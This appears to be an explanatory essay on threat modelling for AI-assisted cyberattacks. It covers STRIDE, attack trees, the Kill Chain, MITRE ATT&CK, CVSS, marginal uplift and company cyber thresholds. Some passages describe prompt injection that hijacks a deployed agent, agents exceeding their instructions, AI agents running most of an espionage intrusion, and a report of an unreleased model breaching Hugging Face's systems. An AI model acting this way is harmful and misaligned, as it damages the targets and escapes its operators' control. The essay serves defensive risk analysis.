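# Threat models for AI-assisted cyberattacks: attack surface, prerequisites, impact and countermeasures

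## What a threat model for AI-assisted intrusion has to state

A threat model is a structured description of who might attack a system, how they would do it, what they would need, what effect the attack would have and which defences it would face. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Software designers and network defenders have used it since at least the 1990s. The companies that build large AI models now write threat models too, because an AI model can help someone break into a computer system and in some cases can carry out most of the intrusion itself.

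An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, and it is AI-assisted when an AI model does some of the work. Criminals and spies carried out intrusions for decades without AI, so analysts are interested in marginal uplift, which is how much the AI adds to what a human with the same access could already do. Measuring it requires holding everything else about the attack constant, and the threat model has to state what those other conditions are.

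In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. The purpose is to make decisions. For example, a firm that can afford only one improvement may have to choose between better backups and stricter logins, and the right choice depends on which attackers it expects.

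A threat actor is the person, group or state that carries out or directs an attack. Actors differ in skill, money, patience and goals. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system or act on it; NIST's definition also includes points where an attacker could extract data. An ordinary company's attack surface includes its website, remote-login service, staff inboxes and any AI software that can read company files.

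Attacker prerequisites are what the attacker must have before starting: access, skill, tools, money and information. Starting access should be listed separately, since someone who already holds a staff password has much less left to do than someone who knows only the company's name. The attack chain is the sequence of steps from first research on the target to the final harm. Impact is that harm, as distinct from the access that made it possible. For example, an intruder with access to a hospital network might only read harmless files or might shut down patient records. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the expected harm. Countermeasures that belong to the AI developer, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware, are called safeguards. Others belong to the target, such as backups or a person who watches for alarms.

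### Four older tools

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams a list of six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data without authority), repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure (seeing what one should not), denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* describes a version in which engineers diagram how data moves through a product and check every element against the six. Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something bad that could happen, a vulnerability is the flaw that lets it happen, and an attack is the act of exploiting that flaw.

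STRIDE helps designers avoid overlooking a whole category of threat. It doesn't cover who the attacker is, how likely the threat is or how much harm it would do, so a payroll system and a hobby website can have much the same STRIDE list.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and others are steps that the attacker must all complete (AND). The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upward. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only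 to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. By the same arithmetic, an AI that makes one step cheaper lowers the cost of the whole attack only if that step is on the cheapest route or the saving creates a new cheapest route.

An attack tree can include probabilities as well as costs, but it doesn't supply these values. Schneier expected analysts to research each one and to read the tree together with what they know of the attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance for risk. The tree also leaves out harm, except as a cut-off. For example, the owner of a safe with $100,000 in it might ignore any attack that costs more than that.

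Neither tool puts the steps in order of time. The Cyber Kill Chain does. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper that first appeared in 2011, divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance, or research on the target.
2. Weaponization, in which the attacker builds a malicious file.
3. Delivery of the file, for example by email.
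4. Exploitation, when the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation of something that lets the attacker stay.
6. Command and control, a link back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives, usually theft of data.

The attacker needs all seven phases, so one working defence at any phase stops the attempt. From this Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. They assumed that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, so defenders who reconstruct one attempt in full can recognise the next, even if it contains a previously unknown exploit. An AI that produced new tools cheaply would weaken that assumption, a possibility that the paper predates. The chain was designed for well-funded groups that spend years pursuing military or industrial secrets, and it suits them better than a criminal who tries a thousand firms and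 moves on from the ones that resist. The chain includes no estimate of how often each phase succeeds or how large the loss is.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, define a tactic as an attacker's short-term goal, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique as a means of reaching it. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part that covers corporate networks later grew to 14 tactics, a number that many publications still give. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, the maintainers split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", which raised the number to 15. The October release has 227 techniques, including new ones that involve AI, under those 15 tactics,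 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

Strom and colleagues warn readers against treating the catalogue as exhaustive or as a checklist. Most entries come from public reports about suspected advanced persistent threats, the same well-resourced groups that the Kill Chain addresses, and victims keep the great majority of discovered incidents private. An entry therefore means that somebody has used a technique, or that researchers think somebody will, but it doesn't show how often the technique is used. The catalogue lists attacks that corrupt data or disable systems under a tactic called Impact, and data theft under other tactics. None of these tactics includes a measure of how large the harm is, so encrypting the files on one laptop and encrypting those of a hospital network would go under the same heading.

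Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found a further gap in the catalogue when they sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber use. Every action they recorded fitted some entry in the 14-tactic version. But the actor they scored as most dangerous, a group that used an AI to run an espionage campaign, had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors they scored as medium risk. The group stood out because the AI chained steps together with little human direction, and that version of the catalogue had no entry for this. The scores are Anthropic's own and give extra points for tools that make automation easier, so the ranking is weak evidence about danger, but the gap in the catalogue does not depend on the ranking.

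### What AI developers put around these tools

AI companies want threat models to help them decide when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes how they do this. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum recommends building on older tools, using the Kill Chain for the order of events, ATT&CK for techniques and STRIDE for types of threat, and lists what else a company should write down.

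The company first adds its assumptions about the skills, tools and resources the attack needs, the attacker's capability (from a novice to a state-grade group) and goals, and the vulnerabilities in scope. Two analysts can then tell whether they disagree about the AI or only about the attacker.

The threat model should then set out scenarios. The Forum suggests working back from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, using expert surveys, workshops and historical cases like the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017. Each scenario should name the actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. The list omits the target's defences and the likelihood of the attack, so a company can complete the Forum's scenario template without knowing how often the scenario would occur. The Forum does discuss likelihood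 elsewhere, in relation to thresholds. A threshold that specifies an unacceptable level of risk would be the most direct kind, but companies struggle to estimate future risk reliably, and most set thresholds on what a model can do instead.

Starting from the worst case suits a company that wants to know whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it tends to miss large numbers of small attacks whose combined harm might be considerable. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one group that could mount a very large attack.

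Within a scenario, the company looks for bottlenecks, the steps whose difficulty limits how many attacks succeed, and asks whether its AI would make them easier. It also identifies risk factors, meaning likely targets, common techniques and widespread weaknesses. Much of the data for this work comes from outside the AI field. The Forum points to the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security weaknesses in web applications, and M-Trends, a report by the security firm Mandiant based on the incidents it responds to.

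The next item, a link between each scenario and an evaluation (a test of what the model can do), looks like the weakest part of the threat model. If a scenario depends on an AI finding its way through a company network, it makes sense to test whether the AI can do that. But the Frontier Model Forum's own example of a test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and repairing code is very different from breaking into a defended network. The Forum also says that how test results translate into risk is an open question. Its advice on what to compare the results with is stronger. It asks whether the AI does a task significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use.

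The final component is regular updating, as attackers find new uses for AI and as incident reports and test results come in. Member firms agreed on this list of components in discussion, and there is no evidence yet that following it helps a company predict harm better.

### Who the attacker is when an AI takes part

According to the Forum, company thresholds center on two concerns: that AI will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that an AI will carry out an entire attack with no human involved. The AI has a different role in each, and the thresholds mostly leave out a third role. The AI's role determines whose skill, access and intentions go into the threat model.

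When the AI is used as an assistant, it explains, advises and writes code, and a human threat actor carries out the intrusion. The natural comparison is the same person with the same access, using search engines and ordinary tools instead of the AI.

An AI acting as an operator runs the intrusion itself. It is an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. According to Guru and colleagues, people set the strategy in the espionage campaign and kept control of the final removal of data, while the AI executed most of the steps in between. The people are still the threat actor because they direct the attack, but their own hacking skill matters less. Their prerequisites shift towards money for computing, the software that connects the model to its tools, and continued access to the model. A developer can cut off that access unless the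 attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without supervision. The scale of the threat also changes, because the working hours of skilled people no longer limit the number of simultaneous attacks. The fair comparison for an AI operator is a human team that starts from the same position.

In the remaining role, the AI is an agent that the target organisation has itself deployed, with a login and permission to read mail or change files. An outsider may hijack the agent, for instance by planting instructions in something it reads, or the agent may exceed its instructions with no outsider involved. In a hijacking, the outsider is the threat actor and the starting access is whatever the organisation granted the agent, so the agent is both part of the attack surface and the means of attack. An agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to describe in a threat model,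 because there may be no threat actor to name. One of NIST's definitions of *threat actor* is an individual or group that poses a threat, which may not cover this case. Another covers the instigators of risks, which could be read to include the agent. ATT&CK is of limited help because it deals with external adversaries.

The closest precedent is in the STRIDE memo, where Kohnfelder and Garg listed some threats that software design could not fully address. These included administrators who do damage by accident while using excessive rights, and trusted products that violate their users' privacy, intentionally or not. They wanted customers not to use powerful accounts for routine work, and the same advice applies to agents with little change. For this role, the comparison might be an employee with the same permissions. The Forum mentions that some company frameworks separate deliberate misuse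 from unintentional hazards, but its own account of threat modelling is almost entirely about misuse.

### A completed example

The example below is an invented, filled-in threat model for ransomware, a common crime in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. It contains no estimates.

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A criminal group of a few people with moderate skill, who want a ransom |
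| Role of the AI | Assistant; the group's members take every action themselves |
| Target and attack surface | An accounting firm with 30 staff and one remote-login service open to the internet; email and suppliers are out of scope |
| Starting access | None |
| Other prerequisites | Ransomware the group already owns, a subscription to a commercial AI model, a small budget, and whatever the firm's website reveals |
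| Attack chain | Pick the firm, enter through the service, reach the main file store, copy the files, encrypt them, demand payment |
| Assumed bottleneck | Getting from the first machine to the file store |
| Baseline | The same group with the same access and tools, without the AI |
| Likelihood | Attempts per year and the chance that each succeeds, both with and without the AI |
| Impact | Days of lost business, recovery costs, any ransom, exposure of clients' records |
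| Countermeasures | At the developer: refusals and account bans. At the firm: a second login check, offline backups, someone who reads the alerts |
| Expected adaptation | The group moves to an open-weight model, or to a firm with weaker defences |
| Relevant tests | A trial in which people of similar skill attempt the bottleneck step with and without the AI, on a network with an active defender |
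| Reasons to update | A new model, a change to the login service, reports of similar attacks |

The claim that AI can hack companies includes a vague target and suggests that the AI is the operator, but it leaves out the actor, starting access, baseline, defences, likelihood and harm. As a result, almost anything would make it true. An AI agent could take over a simulated company network after testers gave it a staff account and switched off the defences. A criminal could save an afternoon by having a chatbot tidy up some code. An agent could break into a real firm and find nothing worth stealing. These cases call for quite different responses, and someone who hears only the claim cannot tell which of them to prepare for.

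Once the table is filled in, an analyst can change one entry and see what follows. If the firm already keeps good offline backups, the group gets in the same way and the AI is just as useful, but the firm can restore its files, so the remaining impact is mostly the exposure of clients' records. If the group instead starts with a stolen staff password, it no longer has to force its way through the login service, and any help the AI would have given with that step no longer counts toward the uplift.

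## Attacker prerequisites and the comparison with a human who has the same access

Any claim about what an AI adds to an attack must first specify what access the attacker starts with. Suppose an AI agent with a stolen administrator password wipes a company's servers. Anyone else with the password could have done the same, and cancelling it would stop either attacker. If a person with the same access could do the same damage with the same money and effort, the weakness lies in the access, not in the AI.

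A comparison between an AI and a human attacker must match them on access, damage and the resources they need, including labour, time and training as well as money. Resources are easy to overlook because a demonstration shows what an AI did, but not what a person would have needed to achieve the same result.

The argument combines two claims, that the AI adds little and that defenders should secure access. The second can be right even if the AI adds a lot. For example, if AI makes stolen passwords much more useful to criminals, a second login check may still be the cheapest response.

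### How security teams record prerequisites

Security teams recorded prerequisites long before AI, because the seriousness of a software flaw depends on what an attacker needs to exploit it. Many teams rate severity from 0 to 10 using the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS 4.0, 2023) from FIRST, a US non-profit that helps incident-response teams. Three CVSS metrics deal directly with prerequisites.

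| CVSS 4.0 metric | What the scorer records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Requirements | Conditions at the target that the attacker doesn't fully control, such as lucky timing or a position on the network path between two machines | None, Present |
| Privileges Required | The rights an attacker must hold before the attack | None, Low (an ordinary user's rights), High (an administrator's) |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive (such as opening a web page), Active (such as accepting a security warning) |

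A flaw scores higher when attackers need fewer prerequisites to exploit it. FIRST groups flaws by how easily attackers can reach them, and a flaw gets to the top level only if attackers can exploit it over a network, without privileges and without anyone else taking part. Prerequisites also depend on the target. In FIRST's example, a function normally requires administrator rights, but one system grants those rights to everyone without a login. That system's owner can override the published value and score the privilege requirement as None.

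FIRST also applies the same-access comparison to harm. If an attacker needs permission to read data before exploiting a flaw, and can afterwards change the data too, the scorer counts only the new power to change it. If the flaw takes an attacker from seeing some restricted data to seeing all of it, however, the scorer records a total loss of confidentiality rather than only the added access.

CVSS is less useful for measuring what an AI contributes. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker understands the flaw perfectly and knows a good deal about the target. That makes sense for rating flaws, since a flaw isn't harmless just because few people understand it yet. But it means that an AI that supplies the missing knowledge doesn't change the base score. Scorers also disregard how the attacker obtained a privileged login. A separate metric, Exploit Maturity, accounts for tools that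 let unskilled attackers exploit a flaw. But scorers who have no reliable information on it use the worst value by default, so in those cases a capable AI wouldn't change the score either.

Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, has been writing for two decades about bug reports that fail the same-access comparison. Chen (2006) argued in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* that a bug that lets someone run code of their choice is a security hole only if it lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, a burglar who can open a house's windows only from the inside can't use them to break in.

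Chen has reused the title, a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, for many similar cases. Chen (2013) discussed a report that anyone who created a certain file in a certain folder could crash a computer. Only administrators could write to that folder, and an administrator who wants to stop a computer can shut it down. Microsoft still intended to fix the crash, but Chen did not count it as a security vulnerability. A July 2026 post discussed a report that an attacker could switch off security features by changing settings that only administrators can change. So many of these reports arrive that Chen noticed only afterwards that he had already written about the same kind.

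Chen (2023) lists three usual questions for vulnerability reports: who is the attacker, who is the victim, and what has the attacker gained? In the report Chen discusses, the attacker and the victim were the same person. Another 2023 post describes Microsoft asking a finder what an attacker could do with the issue that they couldn't do without it. The finder did not know. The attack began with the victim running the attacker's program, so the attacker could already run anything the victim could.

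The same question applies to AI. If testers give an AI agent administrator rights and it then disables the alarms, they learn something about what the agent can and will do, but much less about how much danger it adds, because a person with the same rights could also have disabled them.

### Marginal risk in the 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this way of thinking into a procedure for AI. They wanted to know the *marginal risk* of open-weight models, meaning the extra risk that these models create compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They based the procedure on threat modeling from computer security, and one of their two worked examples is the automated search for software vulnerabilities. The procedure has six steps:

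1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, individual hackers, small groups or states use automated tools to find flaws in software.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open models. Attackers already had such tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Attackers also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
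3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. Criminals advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models at all.
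5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

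Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection was low. They limited this conclusion to that kind of attack and noted that others, such as writing malware, would need their own analysis. They also warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safer than open ones. A developer can monitor a closed model, but may struggle to tell attackers from defenders because looking for vulnerabilities is legitimate work for many people.

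The procedure is still useful, but the 2024 conclusion is no longer a reliable description of current models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model qualifies if it can, with no human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed) for many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Either capability casts serious doubt on the assumption about the balance between attack and defence. It doesn't show that attackers have gained more than defenders, since defenders can use such a model to find and repair the same flaws.

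Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish alone that open models increase the risk. A summary published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an MIT study as a cautionary tale of what can go wrong without a comparison to closed models or web search. The summary also says that looking at the whole route from model to harm has the practical benefit of including remedies outside the model, such as protecting the systems that attackers would target.

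The framework gives no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risk, and it can't deal with risks that nobody has thought of yet. It also describes the size of the marginal risk only in words ("low" or "considerable").

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Putting numbers on marginal uplift takes two measurements from the same starting access. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of success under the baseline and p₁ the chance with the AI. Then:

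- uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀
- uplift as a ratio = p₁ / p₀

An AI that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3% triples it, which means 20 extra intrusions over 1,000 attempts. One that raises it from 60% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.33 but adds 200 intrusions over the same number of attempts. The difference in percentage points is therefore a better guide to harm than the ratio. The ratio is useful for estimating the AI's effect in a setting with a different baseline rate, if there is reason to think that the AI multiplies success by about the same factor there.

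Ratios are unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. If 1 person in 50 succeeds without the AI and 3 in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, but one more success in the baseline group would cut it to 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio is undefined. The same formulas apply to the number of intrusions or the money lost. With hours or costs, a ratio below 1 means the AI helped.

The result also depends on the baseline. With a no-AI baseline, people have only what they already know unless the analyst gives them other resources. With a baseline of existing tools and search engines, they have what an attacker would ordinarily use. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials as comparisons with resources of this kind. With a baseline of another available model, they have the best AI they could get anyway. In the invented figures below, the same attacker succeeds 33% of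 the time with a new model.

| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 23 points | 3.3 |
| Existing tools and search engines | 22% | 11 points | 1.5 |
| Another available model | 30% | 3 points | 1.1 |

Depending on the baseline, an accurate report could say that the new model more than triples an attacker's success or that it makes hardly any difference. A government measuring how far AI as a whole has changed the threat needs one of the baselines without AI. A developer deciding whether to release another model has reason to compare it with the models already available, provided that attackers can use them. A rival model that refuses most requests for malware is a much weaker alternative than an open-weight model with no such safeguards. Many search engines now return AI-written answers, so a group that researchers describe as having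 only a search engine may be getting AI help too.

### Where the same-access comparison breaks down

The comparison with a human who has the same access is weakest at measuring the effect of scale. Suppose a criminal attempts 10 intrusions a month and succeeds in 30% of them, for a total of 3. With an AI agent, the same criminal attempts 100 and succeeds in 33%, for a total of 33. Success per attempt has risen 1.1-fold, and total successes have risen 11-fold. A tester who compared one attempt by the AI with one attempt by a person would report almost no uplift, even though the AI led to 30 extra intrusions. Of these, 27 come from the added attempts, which would have succeeded even at the old rate, and 3 come from the better rate. Risk modellers call the rise in success per attempt *efficacy uplift* and the rise in attempts *volume uplift*.

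The example assumes that the 90 added targets are as easy as the original 10 and that nobody reacts to the surge. If the criminal had been choosing the easiest firms all along, or if security companies spot the same method at dozens of clients, the added attempts will succeed less often. CVSS does address scale in a supplementary metric called Automatable, which records whether attackers can reliably automate the first four phases of the Kill Chain, from research on the target to running their code, across many targets. An AI agent could change the answer from "no" to "yes", but that wouldn't affect the score.

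Speed matters when attackers are racing defenders. If a software company published a security update and a firm took seven days to install it, a skilled person who needed ten days to work out an attack on the repaired flaw would be too late, but an AI that needed one day would get in. With unlimited time, both would do the same damage from the same access, so testers who don't limit the time will miss the difference. One of Meta's thresholds takes speed into account, since it refers to an AI that finds and exploits critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them.

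Which person the AI should be compared with depends on the attacker's skill. An employee with a grudge or a buyer of stolen logins may have access but little idea of what to do with it. An AI might add a great deal to what this person could do alone, though it adds nothing beyond what an expert with the same login could do. Both comparisons are correct, but a threat model for an unskilled attacker should use the comparison with the unskilled person working alone.

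Chen's examples are persuasive partly because the access alone is enough to cause harm in all of them. An administrator needs no special skill to shut down a computer. But getting from a clerk's account to a firm's main file store takes skill that many clerks lack. The same-access argument is weak when a difficult step like this remains between the access and the harm.

An AI may also help the attacker get the access. An outsider's chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of doing damage once inside. Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of obtaining a staff password and, with it, a 50% chance of reaching the files. The overall chance is 1%. If an AI that writes convincing messages raises the 2% to 6% and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 3%. The ratio of the chance with AI to the chance without it is therefore 3 when measured from outside, but 1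 when measured from the moment the criminal has the password. Starting both attackers without the password includes the AI's help in the comparison. Chen reasons similarly in a comment under one of the 2023 posts, where he says that the vulnerability is in how an attacker managed to plant a file, not in what the file does afterwards.

The comparison is hardest to make when the AI itself holds the access, as a company's own agent does. Chen (2016) discusses a close parallel in ordinary software, a highly privileged service that ran any command an untrusted user sent it. The vulnerability was in the service, which should have checked the user's input. The case easily meets Chen's usual tests for a vulnerability, because the attacker is an outsider with few rights, the victim is the system's owner, and the attacker can now do anything the service is allowed to do.

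Those answers stay the same when an AI agent replaces the service. The outsider got the agent's permissions only through the agent, so it would be misleading to reply that an employee with those permissions could do equal damage. A fairer test is to send the same deceptive message to the agent and to an employee with the same permissions, then compare how often each acts on it and how much harm follows. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage in either case, so access is still a large part of the problem.

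### What company thresholds compare an AI with

The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds in six members' safety frameworks as of January 2026. These are the points at which the companies promise further assessment or stronger safeguards. The table sorts the thresholds by attacker and baseline, and omits Microsoft's two lowest levels.

| Company and level | Attacker's skill | Baseline | What the AI must do |
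|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Other public research and tools | Give "material" uplift in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Not named | Not named | "Significantly" enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | Not named | Give "sufficient" uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
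| Meta | Not named | Not named | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical new flaws before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium | Not named | Give "meaningful" uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | Not named | Give the novice "meaningful" uplift in exploiting major flaws, or enable the expert to use new strategies against hardened targets |
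| OpenAI, High | Not named | Today's bottlenecks | Remove what limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not named | Not named | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or run new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without people doing the work |

Only Amazon's threshold specifies both an attacker and a set of alternatives, so it comes closest to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's Critical level describe what the AI can do by itself, without any comparison. That makes them easier to test, since nobody has to recruit people and give half of them an AI. But a model could cross such a threshold and add little because attackers already have another model that is just as good, or it could greatly help a person with a stolen login without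 ever crossing the threshold.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's High level, calling it vague and objecting to its emphasis on automation, since AI might enormously increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. The objection is a good one, although the threshold's opening words, about removing bottlenecks to scale, are broad enough that OpenAI would have to decide whether they cover some help to human attackers.

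The Forum notes that company frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may gain less from AI at first but can do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception.

At least two companies have revised or begun to revise their frameworks since January 2026. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant risks, but not yet for cyber attacks. It also describes how Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable once a model has reached a threshold. One consideration is whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case Google reasons that releasing its own would probably add little risk. Google therefore does use other available models as a baseline, though when deciding on a release.

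OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company still used the same wording for Critical when it assessed Astra in August 2026. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

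The Forum acknowledges that the words in quotation marks in the table have no agreed meaning. Because "significant" is ambiguous, developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable, which the Forum accepts may make companies' decisions hard to compare. It suggests that companies agree on a definition, and lists the meaning of "significantly enable" as an open question. For outsiders to check a threshold, it would have to specify the person, the starting access, the baseline, the task and the size of the effect. For instance, it might apply when people with a year of IT experience and an ordinary staff account have a success rate on a stated task 10 percentage points higher with the model than with existing tools.

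*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same vagueness across the industry. The study, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The missing definitions are evident from the thresholds themselves, but the scores involve subjective judgement and cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The low marks also reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs.

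Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the one before it. Every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the attacker's chance rises from 30% to 45%. Companies could detect this by also reporting uplift over a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

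## Mapping the attack surface and finding the steps where AI lowers the cost

To estimate what an AI adds to an attack, analysts split the attack into steps. For each step, they ask what the target exposes and how much time, skill and money the attacker needs. The table shows this breakdown for the ransomware group and the 30-person accounting firm from the earlier example. The figures are invented and assume that the group works without AI.

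| Step | What the firm exposes | Hours | Skill | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and research the firm | Website, staff names | 5 | Low | $0 |
| Get in | Remote-login service | 25 | Moderate | $300 |
| Reach the main file store | Staff accounts, internal machines | 40 | High | $0 |
| Copy and encrypt the files | File store, any connected backups | 10 | Moderate | $200 |
| Collect the ransom | Nothing further | 20 | Criminal contacts | $500 |

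The attack takes 100 hours, 40 of which are spent reaching the file store. If an AI halves the time for that step, the attack takes 80 hours, and a group with 400 hours a month can carry out five attacks instead of four. Even if the AI did that step instantly, the other steps would still take 60 hours, so the group could carry out fewer than seven. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and the AI cuts that step's time by a fraction *r*, the attack takes 1 − *s* × *r* of its original time.

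Skill doesn't add up the way hours do, so an analyst who counts only hours would miss two effects of AI. If only one member of the group knows how to reach the file store, an AI that teaches the others may not save any time on a single attack, but it lets the group run several attacks at once. It also lets groups with no such member start carrying out attacks.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied this kind of analysis to real attacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They were mainly worried that AI could make complex attacks much cheaper. Such attacks have needed months of expert work, which has limited them to well-funded groups, and an AI that automated the expensive steps would open them to others. They proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI models improve, much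 as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

They built the basket from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with public lists of major incidents and Mandiant's data on breaches. It contains seven types of attack:

- phishing, or deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
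- SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run

The team favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion suits an early-warning system, but it makes the selection a poor guide to cyberattacks in general, because the chosen attacks are likelier than most to benefit from AI.

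The dataset of 12,000 attempts also covers only the use of Google's own Gemini models by known advanced persistent threat groups from more than 20 countries. It can't include groups that Google failed to identify, or people who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Many of the examples are mundane, such as reading up on published flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. An entry shows that someone tried to use AI for a step, which is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show that an attack succeeded or that the AI made a difference.

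To find the bottlenecks, the team made a first pass through Mandiant's data and then surveyed ten offensive-security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two of the attacks and estimated how many days each phase would take a Google security expert of median skill working without AI tools. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

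| Phase of the Kill Chain | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

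The shares are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, because they add up to about 100%. The paper describes them as averages over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but then no share could be below 10%.

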